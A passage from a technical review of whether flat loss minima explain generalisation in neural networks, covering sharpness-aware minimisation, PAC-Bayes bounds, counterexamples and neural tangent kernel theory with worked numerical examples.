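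Later in training, small batches led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones, meaning ones with lower loss. Their theory attributes this to noise in the gradient, which favours flatness over a close fit. They therefore recommend starting with small batches and increasing the batch size late in training, to trade some width for depth. This makes sense for language models, which usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so a lower training loss tends to mean a lower loss on new text as well.

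Kalra and colleagues measure basin width by how large a fine-tuning step can be before it raises the loss on the pre-training data. A step below that size keeps the model in its "pre-trained basin", and mixing pre-training data into the fine-tuning data allows larger steps that still stay within it. Models did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after leaving the basin, but did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when they stayed. Whether staying in the basin helps therefore depends on the task and can't be determined from the basin's size alone.

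### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The step size and the batch size change sharpness as a side effect. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) set out to reduce it directly in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Their method, SAM, tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights, plus an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. Finding that highest loss exactly would take too long, so each update uses two gradients:

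1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current weights $w$, and move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $w+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
2. Compute the gradient again at that point. Return to $w$ and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

In the two-weight network, the worst step of length 0.05 raises the loss by about 0.0025 at the solution $(1,1)$ and by about 0.125 at $(10,\,0.1)$. SAM's objective is therefore lower at the first solution, although both compute the same function. In larger networks, the objective can also differ between solutions that compute different functions, and only those differences can affect performance on new data.

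Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Because SAM needs two gradients per update, they also gave SGD runs of twice the length and reported its better result. These are some of the test errors, averaged over five runs:

| Network and data augmentation | CIFAR-10, SGD → SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD → SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, basic, 200 epochs | 3.5% → 2.7% | 18.8% → 16.5% |
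| WideResNet, AutoAugment, 1,800 epochs | 2.2% → 1.6% | 16.1% → 12.8% |
| Shake-Shake, AutoAugment | 1.9% → 1.6% | 14.1% → 12.8% |
| PyramidNet, basic | 4.0% → 2.7% | 19.7% → 14.6% |

These are large improvements for networks that other researchers had already tuned heavily. There is little doubt that SAM can help image classifiers, but Singh and colleagues found that it usually did worse than AdamW for training language models.

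It is less clear whether SAM helps by finding flatter minima. Its two-step procedure leaves out some second-order terms from the gradient of its objective, and restoring them made the results worse in a first test. Foret and colleagues also found that SAM worked better when they split each batch across several processors and computed a separate uphill direction on each. This penalises sharpness on small groups of examples more than sharpness of the full training loss.

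Kaur and colleagues also found that SAM can lower the curvature of the training loss without delivering its usual benefit. With small batches, a larger $\rho$ lowered the top eigenvalue and raised accuracy. With batches of 5,000, it still lowered the eigenvalue, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell slightly. Networks with batch normalisation were an exception. SAM helped them at both batch sizes, though that comparison used a single random seed.

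### When one of the flattest solutions memorises the data

In a small enough problem, researchers can work out exactly which solutions are flattest. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, used inputs of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, where the correct output is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. They applied SAM to one example at a time because theory suggests that this version favours a low trace when the steps are small.

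| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does training with SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases in the first layer | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The two positive theoretical answers depend on conditions on the training data. For networks without biases, the number of random training examples must be at least proportional to the number of network inputs, up to logarithmic factors. For networks with batch normalisation, the training set must have a particular structure, although SAM generalised in practice without that structure.

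A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, so it sets how large the rest of the input must be before the unit switches on. With biases, a network can memorise the data by giving each training example its own hidden unit. Each input is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, and a flat cut can separate any corner from all the others, so a unit can respond to one training example and no other input. The network then outputs the right answer on the 100 training examples and 0 on every other input.

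To see why this network is among the flattest, suppose it fits every example exactly. The trace is then twice the average squared length of the output's gradient. For one example with input $x$ and target $y$, that squared length is

$$(\|x\|^2+1)\,\|v\|^2+\|h\|^2,$$

where $h$ lists the outputs of the hidden units that are on and $v$ their weights in the second layer. An exact fit requires $v\cdot h=y$. Making $v$ smaller therefore means making $h$ larger, and the sum is at least $2|y|\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}$. For these data the smallest possible trace is about 22.3. The memorising network reaches it, and so does a network with four active units that computes the product correctly for every input. What the trace rewards here is a balance between the two layers, and a network can have that balance whether or not it has learned the rule.

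In the experiment with biases, SAM reached a much lower Hessian trace than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse, and its generalisation deteriorated further after 4,000 epochs.

The most surprising result comes from networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of the hidden units for each input. A memorising network is again among the flattest, but training with SAM led to almost perfect generalisation. Since flatness does not distinguish the two kinds of solution, something else about the training must have led to the one that generalises, but Wen and colleagues do not identify it. Their networks are tiny, and they have no proof that SAM always reaches the lowest possible trace. Even so, the result shows that the trace alone cannot explain SAM's success in every case.

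### Regularised networks that end up sharper

In the experiments so far, SAM lowered curvature whether or not it improved generalisation, but it can raise sharpness under other measures. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) gave early evidence that regularisation does not always lead to flatter minima. It reports the top Hessian eigenvalue of DenseNet image classifiers on CIFAR-100. Larger batches gave larger eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues had found, but regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues and still generalise better.

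Israel Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. For each of ten random seeds, they started every version of a network from the same weights and showed it the training data in the same order. They then added weight decay, data augmentation, SAM or some combination of them. Instead of raw Hessian eigenvalues they used the Fisher-Rao norm, relative flatness and the average rise in loss under small perturbations. Despite its name, a higher value of relative flatness means a sharper solution. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

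| Training | Test accuracy | Gap in accuracy (points) | Relative flatness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 28.1 | 35 | 0.186 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 60 | 0.174 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 75 | 0.108 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 89 | 0.096 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 2,903 | 0.077 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 4,971 | 0.014 |

The baseline network was the flattest and performed worst, while the sharpest network performed best. The baseline was also flattest on the other two measures, and the pattern was similar for CIFAR-100. However, sharpness was not beneficial in itself, since weight decay alone made the networks sharper without significantly improving accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while slightly lowering both available sharpness measures.

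Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned. They trained networks to separate an inner circle of points from an outer one. As they moved the circles closer together, the networks became sharper but still classified every training and test point correctly. A network at a sharp minimum may therefore have learned a narrow boundary that the task requires, rather than memorised its data.

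The CIFAR-10 comparison may have a simpler explanation. All the versions were trained for the same number of epochs rather than to the same training loss. The accuracy figures imply that the baseline fitted essentially all its training images, while the network with augmentation and SAM fitted about 97.7%. Once a network has fitted its data, further training can make it more confident and therefore flatter, even by relative flatness. The last column of the table supports this explanation. It shows calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy, which was highest for the flat baseline, only slightly lower with weight decay alone, and lowest for the sharpest network.

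Differences in confidence may also explain why SAM raised sharpness here but lowered it for Kaur and colleagues, who stopped every network at the same training accuracy and measured the top eigenvalue. They probably don't explain everything, but finding out how much they leave unexplained would require comparing networks with the same loss.

### Keeping training away from flat solutions

The strongest result in favour of flatness comes from training networks to avoid it. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) studied grokking and found that relative flatness appeared near the onset of generalisation. When they added a penalty that kept networks away from flat solutions, generalisation came later, even with architectures and datasets that do not normally show grokking.

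Han and colleagues' comparison with neural collapse makes the result more convincing. In neural collapse, a network's internal representations form tight, symmetric clusters, one for each class. This also appeared near the onset of generalisation, but networks generalised equally well whether the researchers encouraged or prevented it. Interfering with a network's geometry therefore doesn't always delay generalisation.

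A delay in generalising is weaker evidence that flatness is necessary than a failure to generalise would be. If a network eventually generalises without becoming flat, flatness is at most helpful. Han and colleagues call it "potentially necessary", which is more cautious than their title. Opazo also found a problem with the penalty, which relied on an upper bound that can change when the network's function does not. Some of the delay may therefore come from the penalty's effect on the weights.

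The result seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 table, where networks with higher values of relative flatness generalised better. But Han and colleagues changed sharpness directly within a recipe, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues changed the recipe and then measured sharpness. As with the made-up networks at the start of this section, flattening could help within every recipe even if the best recipe produces the sharpest networks. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* provides some evidence of this. Flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps among those trained without regularisation, but there was no such pattern among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

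An experiment to reconcile the two results could train networks under each recipe, with and without augmentation and SAM, and compare them at the same loss and confidence on the original training images. Within each recipe, some runs would increase relative flatness and others would decrease it, using the exact measure instead of the upper bound. If the sharper runs generalised worse under every recipe, flatness would matter within a recipe, and the pattern in the CIFAR-10 table would come from differences between recipes. If networks trained with augmentation and SAM generalised equally well when made sharper, flatness could not be necessary in general, and the delay would need an explanation specific to grokking or to the penalty.

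## What has been proved about flatness and generalisation

Experimental results may not hold for other architectures or training recipes, whereas a theorem covers every network that meets its assumptions. Several groups have therefore tried to prove that flat minima generalise, or to construct flat minima that do not. Both kinds of result now exist, under different assumptions.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

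The most general positive result comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. It bounds the average test loss over a whole distribution of networks. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) applied it to sharpness by taking the trained weights $w$ and adding random noise $u$, drawn independently for each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, one standard version is

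$$\mathbb{E}_u L_{\text{test}}(w+u)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_u L_n(w+u)+\sqrt{\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} .$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of the $n$ training examples. The point $w_0$ must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, and is often the starting weights.

The first term on the right is the training loss under noise. It equals the ordinary training loss plus the average rise that the noise causes, which is a measure of sharpness. The second term grows with the distance between $w$ and $w_0$ relative to the size of the noise. More noise shrinks the second term but raises the first, and at a flat minimum the noise can be larger before the first term becomes large.

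Suppose three networks keep a low training error under the noise shown here, with 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Distance from $w_0$ | Second term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 0.45 |

The second network is flatter than the first and has a better bound. The third is as flat as the second but three times as far from $w_0$, so its bound is no better than the first's. The bound therefore always depends on distance from $w_0$ as well as flatness. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* draws the same conclusion, and the later experiments that pair sharpness with complexity are based on it.

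The bound is also consistent with the rescaling argument. In the two-weight network from earlier sections, with $w_0=0$, noise of 0.1 at $(1,1)$ disturbs the output about as much as noise of 0.014 at $(10,\,0.1)$, and the squared distance from $w_0$ in noise units is 2,500 times larger at the second point. The bound is much weaker there, but a weak upper bound does not imply a high test loss.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that the theorem holds for any prior distribution, any distribution of noise and any way of choosing the weights. The noise level $\sigma$ has to be fixed in advance, but Jiang and colleagues allowed for a search over up to 20,000 values, which adds only about 10 to the numerator inside the square root.

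The number of weights is a bigger problem. The second term is below 1 only if the distance is less than about $2\sqrt n$ noise units, or 447 for 50,000 examples. If each of a million weights ends up just one noise unit from where it started, the distance is 1,000 units, so the second term exceeds 1 and the bound doesn't limit the error rate. Choosing a separate noise level for each weight can tighten the bound.

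As *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) also points out, the left side of the inequality is the loss of the noisy networks, but people use the network without noise. Foret and colleagues extended a bound of this kind to the original network by assuming that Gaussian noise does not lower its test loss. This assumption is plausible for a well-trained network but has not been proved.

Ahmed and colleagues claim a more direct corollary, that their Fisher-based flatness implies generalisation. Their proof compares noise of variance $\sigma^2$ with a prior of variance $\sigma_0^2$ and uses the inequality $x-1-\log x\le x$ for every positive $x=\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$. The inequality is false when $x$ is below about 0.37. With a million parameters and $x=0.01$, the variance part of the KL divergence is about 1.8 million, but the proof bounds it by 5,000. Sharp minima force the noise to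 be small, so the mistake matters most when comparing them with flat minima, as the corollary does. Some version of the corollary may be true, but this proof does not establish it.

### Flat minima that fail in convex problems

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. Smooth convex problems have no bad local minima, and when some setting of the weights fits all the data, ordinary gradient descent generalises about as well as any method can. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, show that flat minima can generalise poorly even on such problems. Their definition of flatness is very strict, requiring the loss to be exactly zero throughout a ball of radius $\rho$ around the solution.

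In one example, each data point is a random list of zeros and ones, with one entry per weight. A weight affects the loss on a data point only if its entry in that list is a one.

1. With $n$ training examples and $2^n$ weights, there is at least a 63% chance that some weight meets a zero in every training example.
2. The training loss does not depend on that weight at all. Setting it to 1 and the others to 0 gives a flat minimum.
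3. Half of all new data points have a one in that position, and the loss on each of them is $\tfrac12(1-\rho)^2$.

The expected test loss is therefore $\tfrac14(1-\rho)^2$, however large $n$ is. The example also has one extra weight that affects the loss on every data point. Setting this weight to $\rho$ and the rest to 0 gives a minimum at the edge of the flat region, where any increase in this weight raises the training loss. This minimum is sharp and has zero test loss.

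Schliserman and colleagues prove that an algorithm that looks for flat regions can pick a flat minimum that generalises badly, even though the same problem has flat minima that generalise perfectly, such as setting every weight to zero. They study gradient descent on the highest loss within a radius $r$, computed exactly. It reaches a flat minimum quickly, but after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ the test loss can be of order $\eta^2(r-\rho)^2T$. The proof places $T$ copies of the bad problem in separate groups of weights. At each step several uphill directions tie for the worst, and an unlucky choice moves the weights by $\eta(r-\rho)$ in a new useless direction. With $\eta=0.25$, $r-\rho=0.04$ and 10,000 steps, these perpendicular moves add up to a distance of 1.

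SAM replaces the exact search with one normalised gradient step. It can fail in a similar way, because normalising turns even a tiny gradient into a full-length uphill step. The gradient is also zero everywhere on a flat valley floor, so SAM may stop just after crossing the edge, at a point that is still sharp, and never reach the interior.

These results rule out any general theorem that flat minima generalise, but they show little about how often failures occur. The number of weights the construction needs doubles with every training example, and for 50,000 examples that number has more than 15,000 digits. The failures of the two algorithms also require a search radius larger than the flat region, and Schliserman and colleagues stress that they analysed the worst case.

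### Units that isolate a few points

Flatness guarantees generalisation in two-layer ReLU networks given enough data, but the amount needed grows quickly with the input dimension. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves this for squared loss and inputs spread uniformly over a ball in $d$ dimensions. It defines a solution as flat if its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$, the stability limit for step size $\eta$. The largest generalisation gap among such solutions goes to zero as the number of training examples $n$ grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$ and no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. For networks with small weights, the gap shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension.

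The next table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the gap at each of these rates.

| Input dimension | Flat solutions, best case | Flat solutions, worst case | Small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4.2 million | 16 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 4.4 trillion | 16 |
| 50 | 47 million | $5\times10^{30}$ | 16 |

The difference arises because the Hessian averages curvature over training examples. Liang and colleagues prove that a low top eigenvalue and a low training loss together limit a weighted sum of the sizes of the hidden units, where a unit's size is its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weights. The weighting depends on the training data and is tiny for units that few training inputs activate. A unit that is active on one example in a thousand can have an outgoing weight about 32 times as large as that of an always-active unit and add the same curvature, but a penalty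 on the weights would count that larger weight in full.

High dimensions make such units easy to build. A straight line at 0.8 of a disc's radius from the centre cuts off about 5% of the area, while the equivalent cut through a ten-dimensional ball removes about 0.05% of the volume. Yet 89% of that ball lies more than 0.8 of the radius from the centre, so a ReLU unit can separate almost any training point from nearly all the others. The number of separate regions that units can cut off in this way grows exponentially with the dimension, so a great many functions can be flat on the training data and wrong elsewhere. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering". In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the network that memorised its data also isolated training points this way, with one unit per example.

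Gradient descent does find solutions of this kind. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs, using a step size of 0.9. The top eigenvalue settled around 2.2, as the stability limit predicts, and each unit was active on at most 10% of the data. The mean squared error was about 1.1, compared with 0.055 for a network trained with weight decay. The paper calls these training errors in one place, but they make more sense as errors relative to the true function. The second network also used a much smaller step size, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference.

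### Logistic loss and one input

The loss function matters as well as the dimension. Earlier work showed that, with a single input and squared loss, flat solutions cannot overfit, because a network needs many sharp bends to pass through noisy labels, and these bends increase the curvature of the loss. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that flatness alone does not rule out overfitting under logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes.

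They place $n$ training points at equal distances along a line and give them any labels at all. For every margin $\gamma$, some two-layer network classifies every training point correctly with that margin and has a top Hessian eigenvalue of at most a constant times

$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

For 100 points, this expression is about 4.5 at a margin of 10 and 0.00000003 at a margin of 30. The bends are still there, but confidence has flattened the loss, as it did for the logistic classifier in the section on the Hessian. If the labels are random, such a network has memorised noise at an almost perfectly flat point.

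Gradient descent can reach a flat solution that fits random labels. Qiao and Wang ran it with a step size of 1 on ten points with coin-flip labels. The training loss went to zero, and the top Hessian eigenvalue fell towards zero instead of hovering near 2. With 80 or more points and an ordinary random start, training usually produced a smoother function that did not fit every label.

They prove two ways of ruling out the bad solutions. The first doesn't use flatness: if the outputs are bounded and the length of the weight vector grows more slowly than the number of examples $n$, the generalisation gap goes to zero. The second combines flatness with what they call weak generalisation, meaning that the test loss approaches the best possible value at some rate, however slow. Flatness then improves the rate to about $n^{-2/5}$, so 32 times as much data cuts the excess loss to a quarter.

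The second result relies on the fact that curvature limits how much a function can bend only where its predictions are uncertain. Weak generalisation ensures that the network is uncertain wherever the true labels are uncertain, so flatness keeps the function smooth in those regions. The faster rate applies only in those regions, and requires the network to fit the training data there at least as well as the true function does. The theorem is useful, but it has to assume weak generalisation to prove stronger generalisation.

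### The flattest solutions

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, argue for a narrower claim, that the flattest of all interpolating networks generalise. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian. They assume that the labels depend on only a few directions in the input space (a multi-index model), that the inputs are Gaussian, and that the number of examples equals the input dimension $d$. The network has two layers and no biases, and the loss is squared error.

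To remove the effect of rescaling, they first find the scaling that makes the trace smallest. For a ReLU unit with incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight $a_j$, the minimum contribution is about $\sqrt d\,|a_j|$. The smallest trace that a network can reach by rescaling is therefore

$$\sqrt d\,\sum_j|a_j| .$$

In this setting, the flattest solutions are those with small outgoing weights. A unit without a bias is active on about half of all Gaussian inputs, so it can't be active on just a few points, where a large outgoing weight would add little to the Hessian.

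Their first theorem concerns networks whose hidden units point away from the directions that matter for the labels. The features of such a network are nearly unrelated to the labels, so it can fit the training data only with large outgoing weights. For ReLU, its Hessian trace is at least about $\sqrt n$ times the lowest possible, where $n$ is the number of training examples, or about 100 times for 10,000 examples. Rescaling the weights cannot remove this gap, which is a good answer to the worry that rescaling makes flatness meaningless.

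According to the second theorem, every flattest interpolating network has a low test loss, provided the labels have very little noise. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, the noise would have to be below roughly 0.00007 for a signal of size 1. The theorem also caps the total outgoing weight at almost exactly what a network needs if all its units respond alike. This cap is too low for the target $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$, where it is about 1.62 but a network that computes the function needs a total of 2. A further assumption halves the cap, which excludes even a single ReLU. The proof uses the cap to cancel terms in the test loss, so a looser cap might not work.

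The experiments give the claim some independent support. Vardhan and colleagues fixed the hidden weights at random, with a chosen degree of alignment to the true directions, and solved for the outgoing weights that minimised the trace. When the target combined five directions, the flattest networks also had the lowest test loss. Flatness was poorly related to test loss for a single direction with ReLU units, and unrelated to it for a target that two-layer networks cannot approximate well. None of these networks came from ordinary training, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to reach the flattest solutions.

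Vardhan and colleagues reply that the negative results rely on unusual data. This answers the convex example, which needs an input coordinate that is zero in every training example, but not Wen and colleagues' memorising network, which requires only that a hyperplane can separate each training point from the others. Vardhan and colleagues say that Gaussian inputs rarely allow this, but $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions always do. A ReLU network with biases can therefore memorise such data at the lowest possible trace, which casts doubt on their remark that the results extend to networks with biases.

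### What separates the positive results from the negative ones

Every counterexample contains something large that barely affects the training loss. In the convex problem it is a weight that no training example involves, in the ReLU networks it is a unit that few examples activate, and under logistic loss it is an output so confident that the loss has levelled off. The positive results exclude such cases by limiting size in some way. PAC-Bayes does this through the distance from $w_0$, and the multi-index model does it by leaving out biases, so that the trace measures the size of the weights. Qiao and Wang require either bounded weights or predictions that stay uncertain where the labels are uncertain.

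None of the recent theorems covers networks with more than one hidden layer, normalisation or attention. The exponential rates of Liang and colleagues assume inputs that fill a ball evenly. Photographs don't fill a ball evenly because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so real data may behave as if they had far fewer dimensions than pixels. Liang and colleagues leave general distributions to future work. The logistic result is probably the most relevant to practice, despite being limited to a single input, because most classifiers and language models train with cross-entropy. PAC-Bayes applies to networks of any depth, but the simple Gaussian version usually gives a bound too large to be useful for large networks.

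## The neural tangent kernel as an alternative account

Each of the positive theorems needs some condition besides flatness, so curvature may be the wrong place to start. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, the forum post from 2024, argues for starting with the derivatives of the network's outputs instead. The argument has four premises:

1. The Hessian of the training loss is the sum of the Gauss-Newton matrix, built from the parameter Jacobian $J$, and the residual term.
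2. The loss's own derivatives, which appear in both terms, are "obviously boring", because they do not refer to the weights. With squared loss they only record how far each output is from its target.
3. $J$ is closely tied to generalisation, because it specifies how the outputs change in response to the weights.
4. $J$ also forms the core of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a standard tool for modelling how networks generalise.

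If all four hold, the Hessian is a roundabout way of looking at $J$, and researchers might as well look at $J$ directly.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is correct. The second works for squared loss, but with cross-entropy the loss's curvature shrinks as the network becomes more confident. This could support the post, as a reason to remove the loss from the Hessian, but the loss also determines how $J$ changes during training, which matters a lot with cross-entropy.

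The third premise is true by definition, but only for small changes to the weights. In a linear model, $J$ is the list of training inputs. In a deeper network, the derivative with respect to a weight is the activation entering that weight multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the unit it feeds. tailcalled speculates that the Jacobian is therefore closely related to the network's activations, except that a softmax inside the network, for example in an attention layer, can saturate so that no gradient passes through it. $J$ then has zeros for a computation that the output still depends on.

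The post's author has no strong opinion on the importance of the outputs' second derivatives and largely sets them aside, because $J$ seemed so obviously important. Omitting them does no harm at an interpolating minimum with squared loss, where the residual term that contains them vanishes, but Papyan found that this term mattered in trained classifiers.

The omission also affects the proposed replacement. A small step $\delta$ in the weights changes the gradient of the output $f_a$ by $\nabla^2 f_a\,\delta$, so the second derivatives make $J$ change during training. In the two-weight network $f=abx$, the Jacobian at $x=1$ is $(b,a)$ and $JJ^\top$ is $a^2+b^2$. Training from $(0.1,\,0.2)$ raises $JJ^\top$ from 0.05 to 2.0, a 40-fold change that $J$ at the starting point does not show.

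The fourth premise needs a longer test, because it depends on what the kernel can predict.

### One set of eigenvalues in two matrices

For a network with one output, the NTK of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$K(x,x')=\sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_j}.$$

The neural tangent kernel describes how far a small gradient step on one input moves the network's output on another. On the training set, these values form the matrix $JJ^\top$, with a row and a column for each example.

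This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $J^\top J$. Suppose $J^\top J\,v=\mu v$ with $\mu \neq 0$. Multiplying both sides by $J$ gives $JJ^\top(Jv)=\mu\,(Jv)$, so $\mu$ is also an eigenvalue of $JJ^\top$, with eigenvector $Jv$. The same steps work in the other direction. For squared loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix is $J^\top J/n$, so its non-zero eigenvalues are those of the kernel divided by the number of examples $n$.

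At an interpolating minimum, the non-zero eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$ are also those of the Hessian, so switching to the kernel adds nothing if one looks only at the largest eigenvalue or the trace. The kernel is useful because each eigenvector of $JJ^\top$ assigns a value to each training example, which one can compare with the targets, and because the formula for $K$ also applies to inputs outside the training set.

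A linear model with two weights shows the difference. Let $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with a single training input $(2,1)$ and target 5. The loss is $\tfrac12(2w_1+w_2-5)^2$, and its Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 5 and 0. The kernel on the training set is the single number $2^2+1^2=5$. Every pair of weights with $2w_1+w_2=5$ is a minimum, and the curvatures are 5 and 0 at all of them.

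Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction $(2,1)$ and stops at the weights $(2,1)$. The weights $(0,5)$ fit the example equally well. On the new input $(1,0)$, the first solution predicts 2 and the second predicts 0. The Hessian provides no basis for preferring either solution.

The kernel correctly predicts the output that training reaches. Its value for the new input and the training input is $(1,0)\cdot(2,1)=2$, so whenever a gradient step raises the training output by 5, it raises the output on $(1,0)$ by 2. Training has to raise the training output from 0 to 5, so the prediction is 2. The prediction depends on the starting weights. From $(-2,4)$, which also gives 0 on the training input, gradient descent ends at $(0,5)$, where the output on $(1,0)$ is 0 instead of 2. The kernel predicts the change in the output on a new input, so the full prediction is that change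 plus the untrained network's output.

All the solutions have the form $(2,1)+c\,(-1,2)$. They all predict 10 on the input $(4,2)$, but on $(1,0)$ they predict $2-c$, which can be any number, so the data don't determine that prediction. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, use the same fact to estimate how uncertain a trained network's predictions are. They replace the network with its linear approximation at the trained weights, add random noise to those weights, and train the linear model again. They repeat this to get a set of solutions that fit the data, and measure uncertainty by how much the solutions' predictions vary on a new input. They report results as good as or better than those of leading methods, with less computation than training several networks from scratch.

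### What a fixed kernel learns first

If the kernel stays constant during training, one can solve for the network's output at every moment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, give the solution for squared loss, very small steps and a network that outputs zero at the start:

$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\left(I-e^{-K(X,X)\,t/n}\right)y .$$

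$X$ stands for the training inputs, $y$ for their targets and $t$ for training time. The exponential shrinks the remaining error along each eigenvector of $K(X,X)$ by a factor of $e^{-\mu t/n}$, where $\mu$ is the eigenvalue. As $t$ goes to infinity, the exponential tends to zero, leaving $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$. This is kernel regression without a penalty, and in the linear example it gives $\tfrac25\times5=2$.

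If two similar training inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other, the kernel matrix has eigenvectors $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 1.8, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 0.2. When both targets are 1, training removes 99% of the error by time 5.1. When the targets are 1 and −1, this takes until time 46, because the update from each example pushes the other's output away from its target.

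The Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 in both cases. In a model that is linear in its parameters and trained with squared loss, the Hessian does not depend on the labels. Replacing every label with a random one would leave the solution exactly as flat, so no measure computed from the Hessian can distinguish a model that has learned a rule from one that has memorised noise. In real networks the labels can influence the curvature, because training changes $J$.

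Very wide networks come close to having a constant kernel. If a network with $m$ hidden units divides its output by $\sqrt m$, each weight's gradient is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so with 10,000 units each weight moves by roughly a hundredth. Together, these small movements are still enough to fit the data, but no single unit changes much. Li and colleagues describe a theorem of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss. Under certain initialisations and for a large enough width, the network's output stays, with high probability, within any chosen distance of the kernel solution on all inputs and at all times.

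### A formula for test error

Predicting test error requires the kernel's eigenvalues over the whole distribution of inputs. There the kernel splits into eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so that $K(x,x')=\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$, and the target function is a sum $\sum_i v_i\phi_i$. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the average test error from the eigenvalues and the target coefficients $v_i$. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler derivation and an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. Without a penalty term, the calculation has three steps:

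1. Find the number $q$ for which $\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+q)$ equals the number of training examples $n$.
2. Compute the learnability $s_i=\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+q)$ of each eigenfunction. This is the fraction of $v_i$ that kernel regression recovers on average.
3. The expected squared error on new data, whose labels carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$, is

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i s_i^2}\left(\sum_i(1-s_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\right).$$

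With 20 examples, a kernel with 10 eigenvalues of 9 and 110 eigenvalues of 1/9 has $q = 1$, so the learnabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. The table gives the test error for two noise-free targets of size 1, one made up of eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues and the other of those with small eigenvalues.

| Training examples | Target in large eigenfunctions | Target in small eigenfunctions |
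|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 0.0005 | 0.65 |

The expected trace of the Hessian is the sum of the eigenvalues, about 102 for both targets, but the targets differ in how well they match the kernel. For the second target, kernel regression generalises worse with 20 examples than with none, because it fits the examples with functions it learns more easily than the target.

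Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 multiplies $q$ by 100 and leaves every learnability unchanged. All the minima become 100 times sharper by any eigenvalue measure, but the test error stays the same. In this theory, therefore, the overall level of curvature does not affect how well an interpolating solution generalises.

The relative sizes of the eigenvalues do matter, partly because they affect how much damage noise does. The factor in front of the bracket is 1.85 for this kernel with 20 examples. For a kernel with 21 equal eigenvalues it would be 21, so the same noise would do about eleven times the damage. A long tail of small eigenvalues reduces the damage because the regression can spread the noise over many functions.

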